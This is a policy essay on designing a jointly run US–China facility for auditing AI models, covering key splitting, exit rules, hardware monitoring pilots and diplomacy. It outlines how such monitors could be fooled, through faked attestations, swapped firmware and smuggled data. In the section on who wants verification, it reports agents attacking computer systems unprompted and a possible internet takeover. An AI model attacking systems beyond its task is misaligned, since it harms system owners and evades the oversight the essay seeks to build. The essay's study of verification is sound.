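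A slightly different method lets any two of three people recover a key. It hides the key in a straight line:

*y* = key + 5*x*

If the key is 42, the three people receive the points (1, 47), (2, 52) and (3, 57). The machine chose the line's slope, 5, at random, and nobody knows it. Any two points are enough to draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 42, but one point is not enough because countless lines pass through it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979. Real versions use arithmetic that wraps around, as in the first example, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. Curves with more bends can require three, four or any larger number of people.

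The governments still have to choose how many parts are needed to use the key. If every part is needed, anyone who holds one has a veto. Harack and colleagues add that each place that stores a part becomes a weak point. If the key had five essential parts in five cities, an attacker could make it useless by destroying one.

Requiring any two of three key parts avoids this, but if the United States, China and the host each held one, the Americans and the host could unlock a Chinese model without China. China would do better to split the key into two halves and keep one. The other half could be divided among the United States, the host and an international body so that any two of them could rebuild it. Nobody could then unlock the model without China, and the United States alone couldn't delay unlocking forever. But the Americans would lose their veto, so they might refuse. China would also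 need secure copies of its own half.

Somebody could steal the whole key while a machine is creating or rebuilding it, so only machines that both sides have inspected should do this. For example, the organisation that runs the internet's address book already holds public ceremonies to use its most important signing key, and at least three of seven trusted volunteers must attend.

### Staff, and machines that stay sealed

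Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, both the state requesting an urgent inspection and the state being inspected would have to approve the inspectors. A shared facility could apply the same rule to all its staff. To prevent a government from rejecting every competent candidate, each side could be limited to a fixed number of rejections a year. People who had seen secret records might also have to accept limits on their later jobs, like the human assessors discussed earlier.

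The uranium company Urenco shows why these rules should cover contractors too. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to jointly develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. A committee of the three governments oversees the work and must decide unanimously. France later bought the centrifuges for a new plant on "black box" terms, so the French operators run the plant without access to the technology inside the machines.

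These terms were meant to keep the technology from customers, but an insider had already taken it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the project in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they helped the country build nuclear weapons.

Sealed machines are also better suited to uranium than to AI audits. France can confirm that the machines work by measuring the uranium that comes out, but a Verifier that receives the word "pass" from a sealed computer has nothing similar to measure.

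### What kind of institution?

The two rivals could run the facility directly, give it to an international body, or rely on national regulators. If they relied on regulators, an international organisation would check whether each one was applying agreed standards, much as in civil aviation. A related option is peer review, in which groups of experts from member states assess other member countries. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works this way.

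Harack and colleagues expect Verifiers to prefer direct checks, which give them more reliable information, and Provers to prefer national regulators, which make it easier to protect secrets. National regulators seem too weak a check for the United States and China. A Chinese regulator, for example, would be unlikely to report a breach that the Chinese government was helping a company to hide. Relying on national regulators could still be useful for countries that join later and have fewer large AI projects.

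Scher and colleagues propose a mixture of direct and international checks. The United States and China would initially be the only members of an executive council, and all its major decisions would need both countries' agreement. A technical body would do the daily work under a director with a four-year term, renewable once. In an emergency, the director could change some technical limits immediately, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. Each country would also run its own checks and receive everything the technical body learned.

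That last rule is for monitoring AI sites in general and would be unacceptable in a shared facility, where the operators may handle model weights.

#### What nuclear inspectors can and can't do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an international AI inspectorate. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that, roughly once a year, the agency compares what each state reports with what inspectors find and with other evidence, such as news reports and information from other governments. States must also list all the nuclear material at each site. Krawec thinks an equivalent list of the hardware at AI data centres makes sense, but rates it as hard to introduce because no international body has the authority to demand it.

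In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples didn't match its official account. The agency asked to inspect two more sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal, but expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

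The inspectors had found evidence of a false declaration but could not make the government cooperate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise warns that international agreements are hard to enforce during geopolitical tensions, and that diplomacy may be too slow for AI. An international body could give other states a credible reason to act, but those states would have to impose any penalty themselves.

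#### Paying for the facility

The IAEA also owns a reserve of nuclear fuel in Kazakhstan, which is a closer precedent for a shared building. It is meant for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. The reserve opened in 2017 and received its 90 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill one large reactor, in 2019. A Kazakh company stores the uranium, but the head of the IAEA decides who may buy it, using criteria the agency's board agreed in advance. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency negotiated transport agreements with Russia and China.

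Donors provided about $150 million, enough to create the reserve and run it for at least 20 years. A shared facility should also be funded many years in advance. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the members of the executive council would pay the regular budget, so either the United States or China could cripple the technical body by withholding its share. Advance funding would prevent that, and should be affordable for a small auditing site.

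In other ways, the fuel reserve is an easy case, because its uranium contains no secrets, other suppliers can replace it, and no country drew on it in its first few years.

### When a result is unclear

A failed audit may be the result of cheating or a fault, so the two sides need to agree in advance how to respond. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly serious steps:

1. The Verifier asks for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts.
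2. It examines the suspicious site or training run more closely, for example by checking more samples.
3. The Prover allows more intrusive checks, such as tests that reveal more than a yes or no.
4. In an emergency, the Prover turns off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
5. The other parties impose part of a penalty, so that a state can't get away with a long series of doubtful cases.

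Turning off a company's chips could be extremely expensive, so the Verifier should have strong evidence before demanding it. Partial penalties are also risky, because they would fall on some honest states.

Deadlines would stop an accused government from delaying. Scher and colleagues would give it 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days for an explanation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation were unconvincing, the executive council could order an inspection, and the government would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

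The council has to agree unanimously, which is a weakness because China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this would work against a great power.

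A three-quarters vote can't settle a dispute between two members, so a shared facility's rules could make every failed audit automatically trigger a repeat at another site. The rules could also let each side demand a few extra checks a year without the other's consent.

Even when a breach is proven, it may be unclear whether a company or its government was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report breaches on their territory, because a government should usually notice them before foreigners do. Prompt reporting would suggest that the company had acted alone, while a failure to report would suggest that the government was involved, although it might just be bad at supervising companies.

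### Leaving with a model inside

A Chinese company's model could be halfway through a two-week audit in a neutral country when China announces that it is leaving the agreement. The facility would contain the encrypted model and its training records, the Americans' secret tests, and 1,000 chips, half from each country. The company's own copy of the model, in China, would be behind a lock that needs keys from both governments.

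| | Immediate exit | Exit after 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Each side deletes its secrets that day | The records stay until the audit ends |
| **Chips** | Each side wipes its chips and takes them home | All chips stay until the notice ends |
| **Staff** | Chinese staff leave with the host's protection | Both teams keep working |
| **Verdict** | The audit ends without one | Both governments receive one |
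| **Model in China** | The Americans hand over their key | The Americans keep their key until the model passes |

A right to leave immediately is easier for governments to accept, because joining doesn't give their rival power over their secrets. But a company whose model was about to fail an audit could ask its government to leave before the result came out. The Americans would learn only that the audit had stopped, and would have to hand over the key to a model that might be dangerous.

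Under the 90-day rule, the Americans would get their verdict and some time to respond, but China would have to leave a valuable model in a building partly run by a country with which it had just fallen out. China would probably use its emergency right to wipe the facility on the first day. That would break the rules, but the threat of punishment might not deter a government that was leaving anyway.

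A mixture of the two seems better. China could delete its records at once, since it has copies at home and the Americans have no claim to them. Its chips would stay for the full 90 days, and the unfinished audit would count as a failure, so the Americans could keep their key. China would keep control of its secrets, but leaving would not help it escape a bad result. Its engineers might still eventually break the lock at home or retrain the model from an earlier checkpoint.

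The rules of a shared facility should say that if a party suspends its withdrawal and later resumes it, the full notice period starts again. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal in 1993 with one day left, and when it left in 2003, it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day.

The host should also promise to keep the power on, let the staff leave safely and keep its own police out until the chips are gone. If the host sided with one of the rivals and stormed the building, the other could still delete the keys. If the deletion worked, the attackers would get the chips but none of the secrets.

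#### Would a state want to leave?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers a simple model of this choice. Count staying in the agreement as worth 1 to a state. Leaving is then worth:

value of winning the race × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after leaving first

If winning the race is worth 1.5 and an unrestricted race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state would gain by leaving only if its chance of winning were above 74%. That threshold would fall to 56% if winning were worth 2, so the conclusion depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. The model also treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe. Most governments would probably rather lose to a rival than face human extinction, which makes leaving somewhat more tempting than it is in the model.

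Exit rules matter mainly because they change each side's chance of winning the race. If China gave notice and left its chips behind for 90 days, the United States would have time to respond. But if the agreement kept restricting the United States during that time while China ignored it, China's chance of winning would rise. When one side gives notice, the other side's restrictions should therefore end immediately, including any locks on its models. The serious drawback is that a single announcement could restart the race.

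### Preventing abuse

Two-party control protects the United States and China from each other, but it does not protect other countries from the two acting together. If a French company had to send its models to the facility, the two governments could agree to copy them. To prevent this, the owner of a model should always hold an essential part of the key, even if the owner's country has no vote on how the facility works.

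Smaller countries may want a vote as well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns about verification systems that the Global South "can use but cannot govern", and cites concerns that AI companies might gain too much influence over their regulator. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a bloc of smaller states could share one vote. This would give them some influence, but each additional veto would make the rules harder to tighten.

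The most dangerous power is the ability to turn off other people's computers. A government that could do this to a foreign military project could also do it to a newspaper or an opposition party. Baker and colleagues want any shutdown to require approval from several parties. An agreement could also leave out this power and have the facility only report results. Governments would then have to use sanctions or other public measures against a state that breaks the rules.

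Where states do build restrictions into chips, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests always allowing a basic amount of computing. Small groups of chips could run anything, and a model declared safe would stay legal. These exemptions would protect ordinary users, but they would be technically difficult to build into early versions of the chips.

Scher and colleagues' draft goes much further. It would let any member use sabotage or military force to stop an attempt to build a superintelligent AI, if there were credible evidence of one. The member would normally have to try other measures first, keep its response proportionate, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had gone. But each member could decide for itself that an emergency had begun, so a government might use the rule as an excuse for an attack it already wanted to make.

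Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could misuse parts of their plan. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This argument is strongest for people who think superintelligence is close. It gives much less support to sweeping powers under an agreement that only requires safety tests.

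Both governments might also be tempted to use the facility for something other than AI safety. Training records can include private conversations, and a program that searches them for biological weapons could search them for political dissent with only small changes. Requiring consent from both governments wouldn't help if both wanted the search. Outsiders would need to see what each test was for, even if its questions stayed secret. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest that, in domestic regulation, a government could let companies and civil society groups inspect its auditing facility to confirm that it can't expose private data.

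## What must be in place before one is built

Two governments would have no tested equipment to put in the building yet, even if they agreed on a host, staff and exit rules. The closest so far are two small pilots that two companies are running on ordinary AI chips.

### Two pilots

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that records AI work and later re-runs it on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the pilot uses network taps to record what enters and leaves the chips. A trusted copy of the model then receives the same questions and random seed, and a method called DiFR measures how far the recorded answers depart from those the copy would have given. Rounding causes small differences, but a large one suggests that the operator ran a different model. A shared facility could audit inference similarly. Amodo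 is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing a wider range of tools inside a government-funded research institute. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the company's first set-up, two servers with eight H100 chips each. The servers do real work while Lucid tries to prove where they are, how their operator is using them and which model is loaded.

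The operator first signs a description of each job. A separate control board, which switches on before the rest of the server, checks the server's basic software and signs readings of its power use. The server's processors produce attestations that identify the model. A programmable network card limits and measures the traffic without keeping its contents. Another computer in the cluster compares all this with the job description and issues a signed receipt. The receipts form a hash chain, so the operator can't remove one without being noticed.

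The institute will then try to break the system by swapping the memory chips that hold the servers' basic software, faking attestations and power readings, smuggling data out through the network, and tampering with the equipment by hand. Lucid won't see the attack plan in advance and has promised that the results will be public even if they are embarrassing.

This independence may be the most useful part of the project, because few verification tools have faced a serious attacker. Lucid cites a progress review by Amodo that rates four areas as "not on track": the security of the computers that repeat the work, the reporting of results, checks that taps are properly installed, and physical security. Test attacks on complete re-execution systems had not started.

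Even if the pilot succeeds, much work will remain before the method can be used in large data centres. Lucid wants to estimate the amount of computing from power readings with an error of no more than 10%. That is less than two chips' worth of work on 16 chips, but 10,000 chips' worth on 100,000, enough for a large secret training run. False alarms would also increase with the number of chips. The single-chip power study described earlier had one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 16 chips would produce about 44 a day, and 100,000 chips about 270,000.

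Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale its system beyond two servers, and that the system can't detect chips that lack the monitoring equipment. The design also relies partly on the chip companies' own security features. China would distrust those features in American chips no matter how well they withstood attacks by a European institute.

As of early December 2026, neither company seems to have published results from its pilot. Lucid has allowed 18 months for its pilot, so the full results may not arrive until late 2027 or 2028. Lucid also offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish what they find. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* warns that the cabinet may not have any AI chips.

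#### Are the 2025 estimates still reasonable?

According to estimates from 2025, devices outside the chip were months away and new chip features were years away. Developing ways to verify rules on whole data centres was expected to take a few years of serious effort. Harack and colleagues expected that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware but would need major investments in new infrastructure for others.

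The estimate for devices still looks plausible for a demonstration, such as the network device that Cankaya and colleagues designed. But a device that works on a bench still needs much more work before a rival government will let it into its data centres. The estimate for data centres depends on what counts as serious effort, and two pilots of this size probably don't. Subtracting the time since 2025 from these estimates therefore doesn't show that verification is now only a year or two away.

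How soon a facility could open also depends on what it has to protect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says confidential computing can already support checks on less sensitive work at a limited scale, while extremely sensitive work will require serious investment in data centre security. The first facility could therefore check old or public models years before anyone trusts it with new ones.

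### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After the US administration changed in 2025, nobody scheduled a second round of talks.

The two countries revived the talks when President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as saying the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. It also quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling CNBC that the countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the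 dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the US at first issued no matching statement.

The next step was an alert system. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that when Bessent met China's Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, the two sides proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and President Xi Jinping approved a channel for this during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which both promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The statements are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI".

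The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Afterwards, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on the very vague phrase "minimum guardrails".

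None of these reported commitments includes verification. The alert system relies on each government to report its own accidents honestly. A shared facility could do little to check the promise about military decisions, because compliance depends on who gives the order in a command post, not on how the model was trained.

Pre-release testing is a more promising subject. If the two countries compared how they test models for dangerous abilities, they might eventually agree on a test that a shared facility could run. Gilad Abiri's Caixin article on what the dialogue should cover next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), goes further and proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Unlike an exchange of views, a rule of that kind would give inspectors something definite to check.

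A facility might also help after an accident. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have minutes to decide whether it was under attack. An audit lasting days would be too slow to help with that decision. But if the crisis passed, the country whose AI had caused it could take the system's records to a shared facility and show that nobody had ordered the interference.

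### Why each side might want one, or refuse

A shared facility could let a government that wants to slow AI development check that its rival was slowing down too. But it isn't clear that either the United States or China wants to slow down. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and Bessent has called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead of China.

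#### The gap in computing power

The United States has about five times as much AI computing as China, so the same facility could help or hurt either side depending on the rule it enforces. Suppose again that America has 100 units of computing and China has 20. A rule that no training run may use more than 15 units would restrict America more, because China could not go much higher. A rule that each country must halve its training would leave the ratio at five to one. China might see that as an American plan to keep it behind, enforced by foreign inspectors.

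American opponents of an agreement could argue that their country is winning and should keep going. In its May 2026 report on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic says that democracies should lead in AI and avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. But a lead in chips may not produce an equally large lead in models. Fudan University cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that in March 2026 the best American model scored only 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark. If American officials believed that China could soon match their models, they would have more reason to accept limits on both countries.

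#### Chips that American law restricts

The facility would need fast chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China. According to Fudan University, in May 2026 the US Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. An auditing facility with 1,000 chips would need about 0.1% of the roughly 750,000 approved, so the number of chips is unlikely to be the problem.

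The bigger problem is that Chinese engineers would want to take some of the chips apart and study their designs. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, has said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it". The US government would have to grant an exception for the reverse engineering it fears. Using H200s rather than newer chips would make that exception easier to grant, since the United States has already approved the sale of H200s to Chinese companies, which could take them apart in China.

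American rules issued in January 2026 require chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University reports that this has increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. Chips for a shared facility would therefore need a different route, ideally from the factory to the joint testing site with escorts from both sides.

China might prefer to supply its own chips. Domestic companies made more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, and DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, runs on several of them. Fudan University thinks China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers unstable or insecure. Separate American and Chinese clusters, each checking the other's results, would suit China better than a data centre full of Nvidia chips.

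Diplomacy could also make the export rules harder to change. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit. A narrow exception for a jointly guarded facility would be defensible, but opponents could easily present it as a concession to China.

#### Accusations of copying

Before the Beijing summit, the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Distillation means training one model on a large number of answers from a stronger one, so it doesn't require stealing the stronger model.

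A shared facility that releases only a pass or a fail would reveal almost nothing useful to someone trying to copy a model. The risk would be much greater if the facility also trained models or served them to users. The accusations matter politically in both cases, because an American official would have to explain why models that China is accused of copying remotely should be sent to a building with Chinese guards.

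#### Armed forces

Both governments will probably want to exempt their armed forces. Bessent's emphasis on terrorists and criminals makes an exemption easier, since two rivals can agree to keep biological weapons away from a third party without discussing their own weapons. That emphasis would also give a shared facility a sensible first task, testing civilian models for abilities that terrorists could use.

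But if the agreement later limited training, a military exemption would be a serious loophole, because a government could move a forbidden training run to an air force base. The other side could tolerate a small exemption if the number of exempt chips were capped and there were some way to verify the cap. If the exemption were unlimited, audits of civilian models would be largely useless for judging who was ahead.

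### Who is asking for verification, and for what

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research that produces better AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the number of signatories at over 1,300. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, which people can support even if they disagree about the danger.

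The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification technology.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

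Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds proposals for American legislation and says the United States should coordinate with China while keeping its export controls.

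Verification in this plan depends mainly on the evaluators, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. This could work well within one country, but an American company seems unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator the same access as an employee, or vice versa, so the third step needs something like a shared facility. The evaluators could still help prepare for it by finding out which records reveal cheating and which tests companies would accept.

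Amodo gives examples of what companies might have to prove under a pacing agreement. One is that a group of chips is only running models, not training them. Another is that the model doing a company's AI research is a specific one that has passed its tests. These examples are useful because a machine can check them, unlike a claim such as "We are developing AI at a responsible speed."

#### A joint paper on verification

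*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint American, Chinese and British paper, appeared on 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit. Shih, Song and colleagues draw on past cooperation to explore what verification could and couldn't do for the United States and China. They argue that it could let each country make safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping its own, and so widen the range of risks on which they could cooperate.

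Much of the work is turning broad goals into claims that somebody can check. For example, a government can't verify that companies aren't releasing dangerous models until it knows which model, danger and test are involved. A checkable claim might be that the model with a certain hash scored below 20% on an agreed biology test before its release on 1 March.

Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In the biology example, an independent auditor could watch the test, the company could supply a mathematical proof that the model with that hash gave those answers, or monitored hardware could run the test and sign the result. Using more than one approach would make sense, because an auditor can be fooled, a proof takes a lot of computation and hardware may contain a backdoor.

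The paper also considers how the two countries could research these tools in a way that both trust. That may be more urgent than choosing among the tools, because a government is unlikely to rely on equipment that only its rival's engineers understand. Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements will take more research and testing, and help from public authorities and industry.

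Researchers can't commit their governments to anything, and the paper isn't binding, but it shows that Chinese scholars are willing to work on verification with American and British ones. This is encouraging because few people in mainland China seemed to be working on the subject.

#### Chinese views

Chinese officials were positive about the talks after the September summit, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry also says the two countries should work together on both developing and governing AI. A facility that the United States presented purely as a way to restrain AI would therefore probably appeal less to Beijing than one that also helped Chinese companies prove to foreign customers that their models are safe.

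Scholars differ in how much they expect from the talks. Dong wants tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, with copies held by someone other than the developer. Dong notes that cryptography can already prove such things without revealing the model, although the proofs still take a lot of computing. Fudan University focuses on chips, which it calls the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. On this view, Chinese companies' access to chips is part of the safety negotiation, whereas Amodei wants to keep the two separate.

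#### The case for doing less

Some experts think joint verification is the wrong priority. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that it matters far more for each country to get better at building AI safely than for the two to agree to do the same things. They could share a limited amount of information about new threats and how to detect them, through official talks and informal meetings between experts. This needs no inspectors or building and could start immediately.

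Sheehan's approach works for dangers that each country wants to avoid for its own sake. An American company doesn't need a treaty to want its models to obey instructions. The approach works less well where caution is expensive and a rival can profit from it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that doesn't depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But enforcing the brakes requires knowing whether the other side has applied them, so the pact would still need verification.

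Even American companies find mutual testing difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The two companies share a government and courts, and anyone could already use the models. American and Chinese companies would have to agree to far more before they could share a facility.

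### Two explosions in 1988

Amodo suggests learning from the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States still hadn't ratified it in 1988, largely because the governments disagreed about how to measure the explosions.

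The Soviet Union favoured seismometers, which can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away. The Reagan administration wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The blast crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion is. The cable method required foreign scientists at the test site, and the cable could also pick up electrical signals that might reveal something about the bomb.

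The governments tried out the methods together before they had settled the argument. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists took part in measuring an American explosion in Nevada. On 14 September, American scientists did the same at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The talks that led to these joint measurements had begun only in November 1987. In June 1990, the two presidents signed new verification rules that allowed both methods and let the host block the sensitive signals. The treaty took effect that December.

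In the experiment, each country had to host one group of visitors and sent one of its own in return. Neither had to accept the other's method in advance. The scientists also had to solve practical problems, such as how to bring their equipment into a secret site, before diplomats wrote the rules.

An AI experiment would start from a weaker position. The United States and the Soviet Union already had a treaty with a clear limit, and they needed to measure only one number. The United States and China have no limit to verify, and they have less experience with each other's data centres than the superpowers had with each other's nuclear explosions, which they had been recording for decades.

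Even so, the two countries could copy the format. Each could set up a few servers and invite the other's engineers to attach their own taps and power meters. The host would declare most of its jobs but hide some, and the visitors would try to find the hidden ones. If the jobs used only public models and data, a leak would do no harm.

If the visitors found all of 20 hidden jobs, they could be 95% confident of catching more than 86% of similar jobs in future. To be equally confident of catching more than 95%, they would have to find all of 59. Even then, the host might be saving its best disguises for a real agreement.

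### From joint research to a working facility

A sensible plan would start where failure would do little harm and add secrets only as the equipment proves reliable. The table shows one possible order. The costs are for chips alone, at $30,000 each.

| Stage | Chips | Cost of chips | What the machines handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research | None shared | – | Published designs |
| Visits to each other's servers | 16 in each country | About $1 million | Public models |
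| Small test site | 72 | About $2 million | Public models and dummy secrets |
| Audit facility | 1,000 | $30 million | Old models, then new ones |

#### Joint research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies verification as a suitable subject for joint research. It compares research areas by the risk that cooperation would spread dangerous abilities or sensitive information. Sharing a method for checking hashes gives away much less than sharing a method for training better models.

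The two governments would have to let their scientists do this work without fear of breaking export or security laws. China would also need its own team of specialists, with enough money and skill to attack American designs and propose alternatives. If Americans alone could understand the equipment, China would have to trust it without being able to check it. This stage would succeed if both teams agreed on one claim to test, such as "these chips ran only inference", and on what would count as a failure.

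#### Visits and a test site

The visits would show whether the tools can find hidden work on hardware the other side controls, and how many false alarms they raise. A system that raised two false alarms a day would not be ready, even if it found every hidden job.

A small test site, perhaps in a country both sides accept, could then test the parts together. It would have guards, sealed rooms, and machines from both countries. Each side could store a dummy secret there, such as a random 256-bit key, and the other would try to steal it. Each side would also try to plant transmitters, swap machines, and change results without being noticed.

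The hardest part would be getting spy agencies to make a real effort to break into the test site. An agency that found a way in might not report it, so that it could use it later. The two sides could reduce this problem by using different equipment in the final facility, and by inviting attackers from other countries and paying them for every flaw they report. But each government would still have to judge how much its rival was holding back.

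The site should also practise dealing with faults. At the rate of unexpected interruptions that Meta reported for Llama 3, 72 chips would have only about 12 faults of any kind a year, too few to learn much from. The operators could cause more on purpose, without telling the inspectors, to find out whether the inspectors mistake a fault for cheating.

#### The audit facility

If the test site survived, the two governments could build a facility with about 1,000 chips. By then they would need an American export licence, a treaty with the host, several years of funding and a rule to enforce. Without such a rule, they could show that the facility works, but companies would have little reason to bring it their records.

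The first audits could use models that companies had already replaced, so a leak would do limited damage. For perhaps a year, a failed audit would carry no penalty. The two sides would use that time to learn how often honest companies fail, how long an audit takes and whether they can settle a dispute. Companies would bring new models only after that. Monitoring at the companies' own data centres and chip registers would have to be ready at the same time, or a state could leave its forbidden work out of the records.

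Training models inside shared facilities should come later still, because a mistake there could expose a country's best models rather than its old ones. The smaller facility would first have to run long enough for both governments to be willing to put more into it.

The United States and the Soviet Union needed about ten months to arrange and carry out their 1988 experiment, and another 21 months to agree on the rules, even though their measuring methods already worked. Lucid has allowed 18 months to test two servers. If the United States and China began joint research now and some stages overlapped, a reasonable guess is that a working audit facility would take three to five years, so it might open between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

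That is much too late for the dangers Amodei expects within a year. An agreement reached sooner would have to start with existing checks, such as inspectors, power meters, satellite images and whistleblower protections. It could also commit both countries to building the test site and set a date for replacing these cruder checks if the site succeeds.
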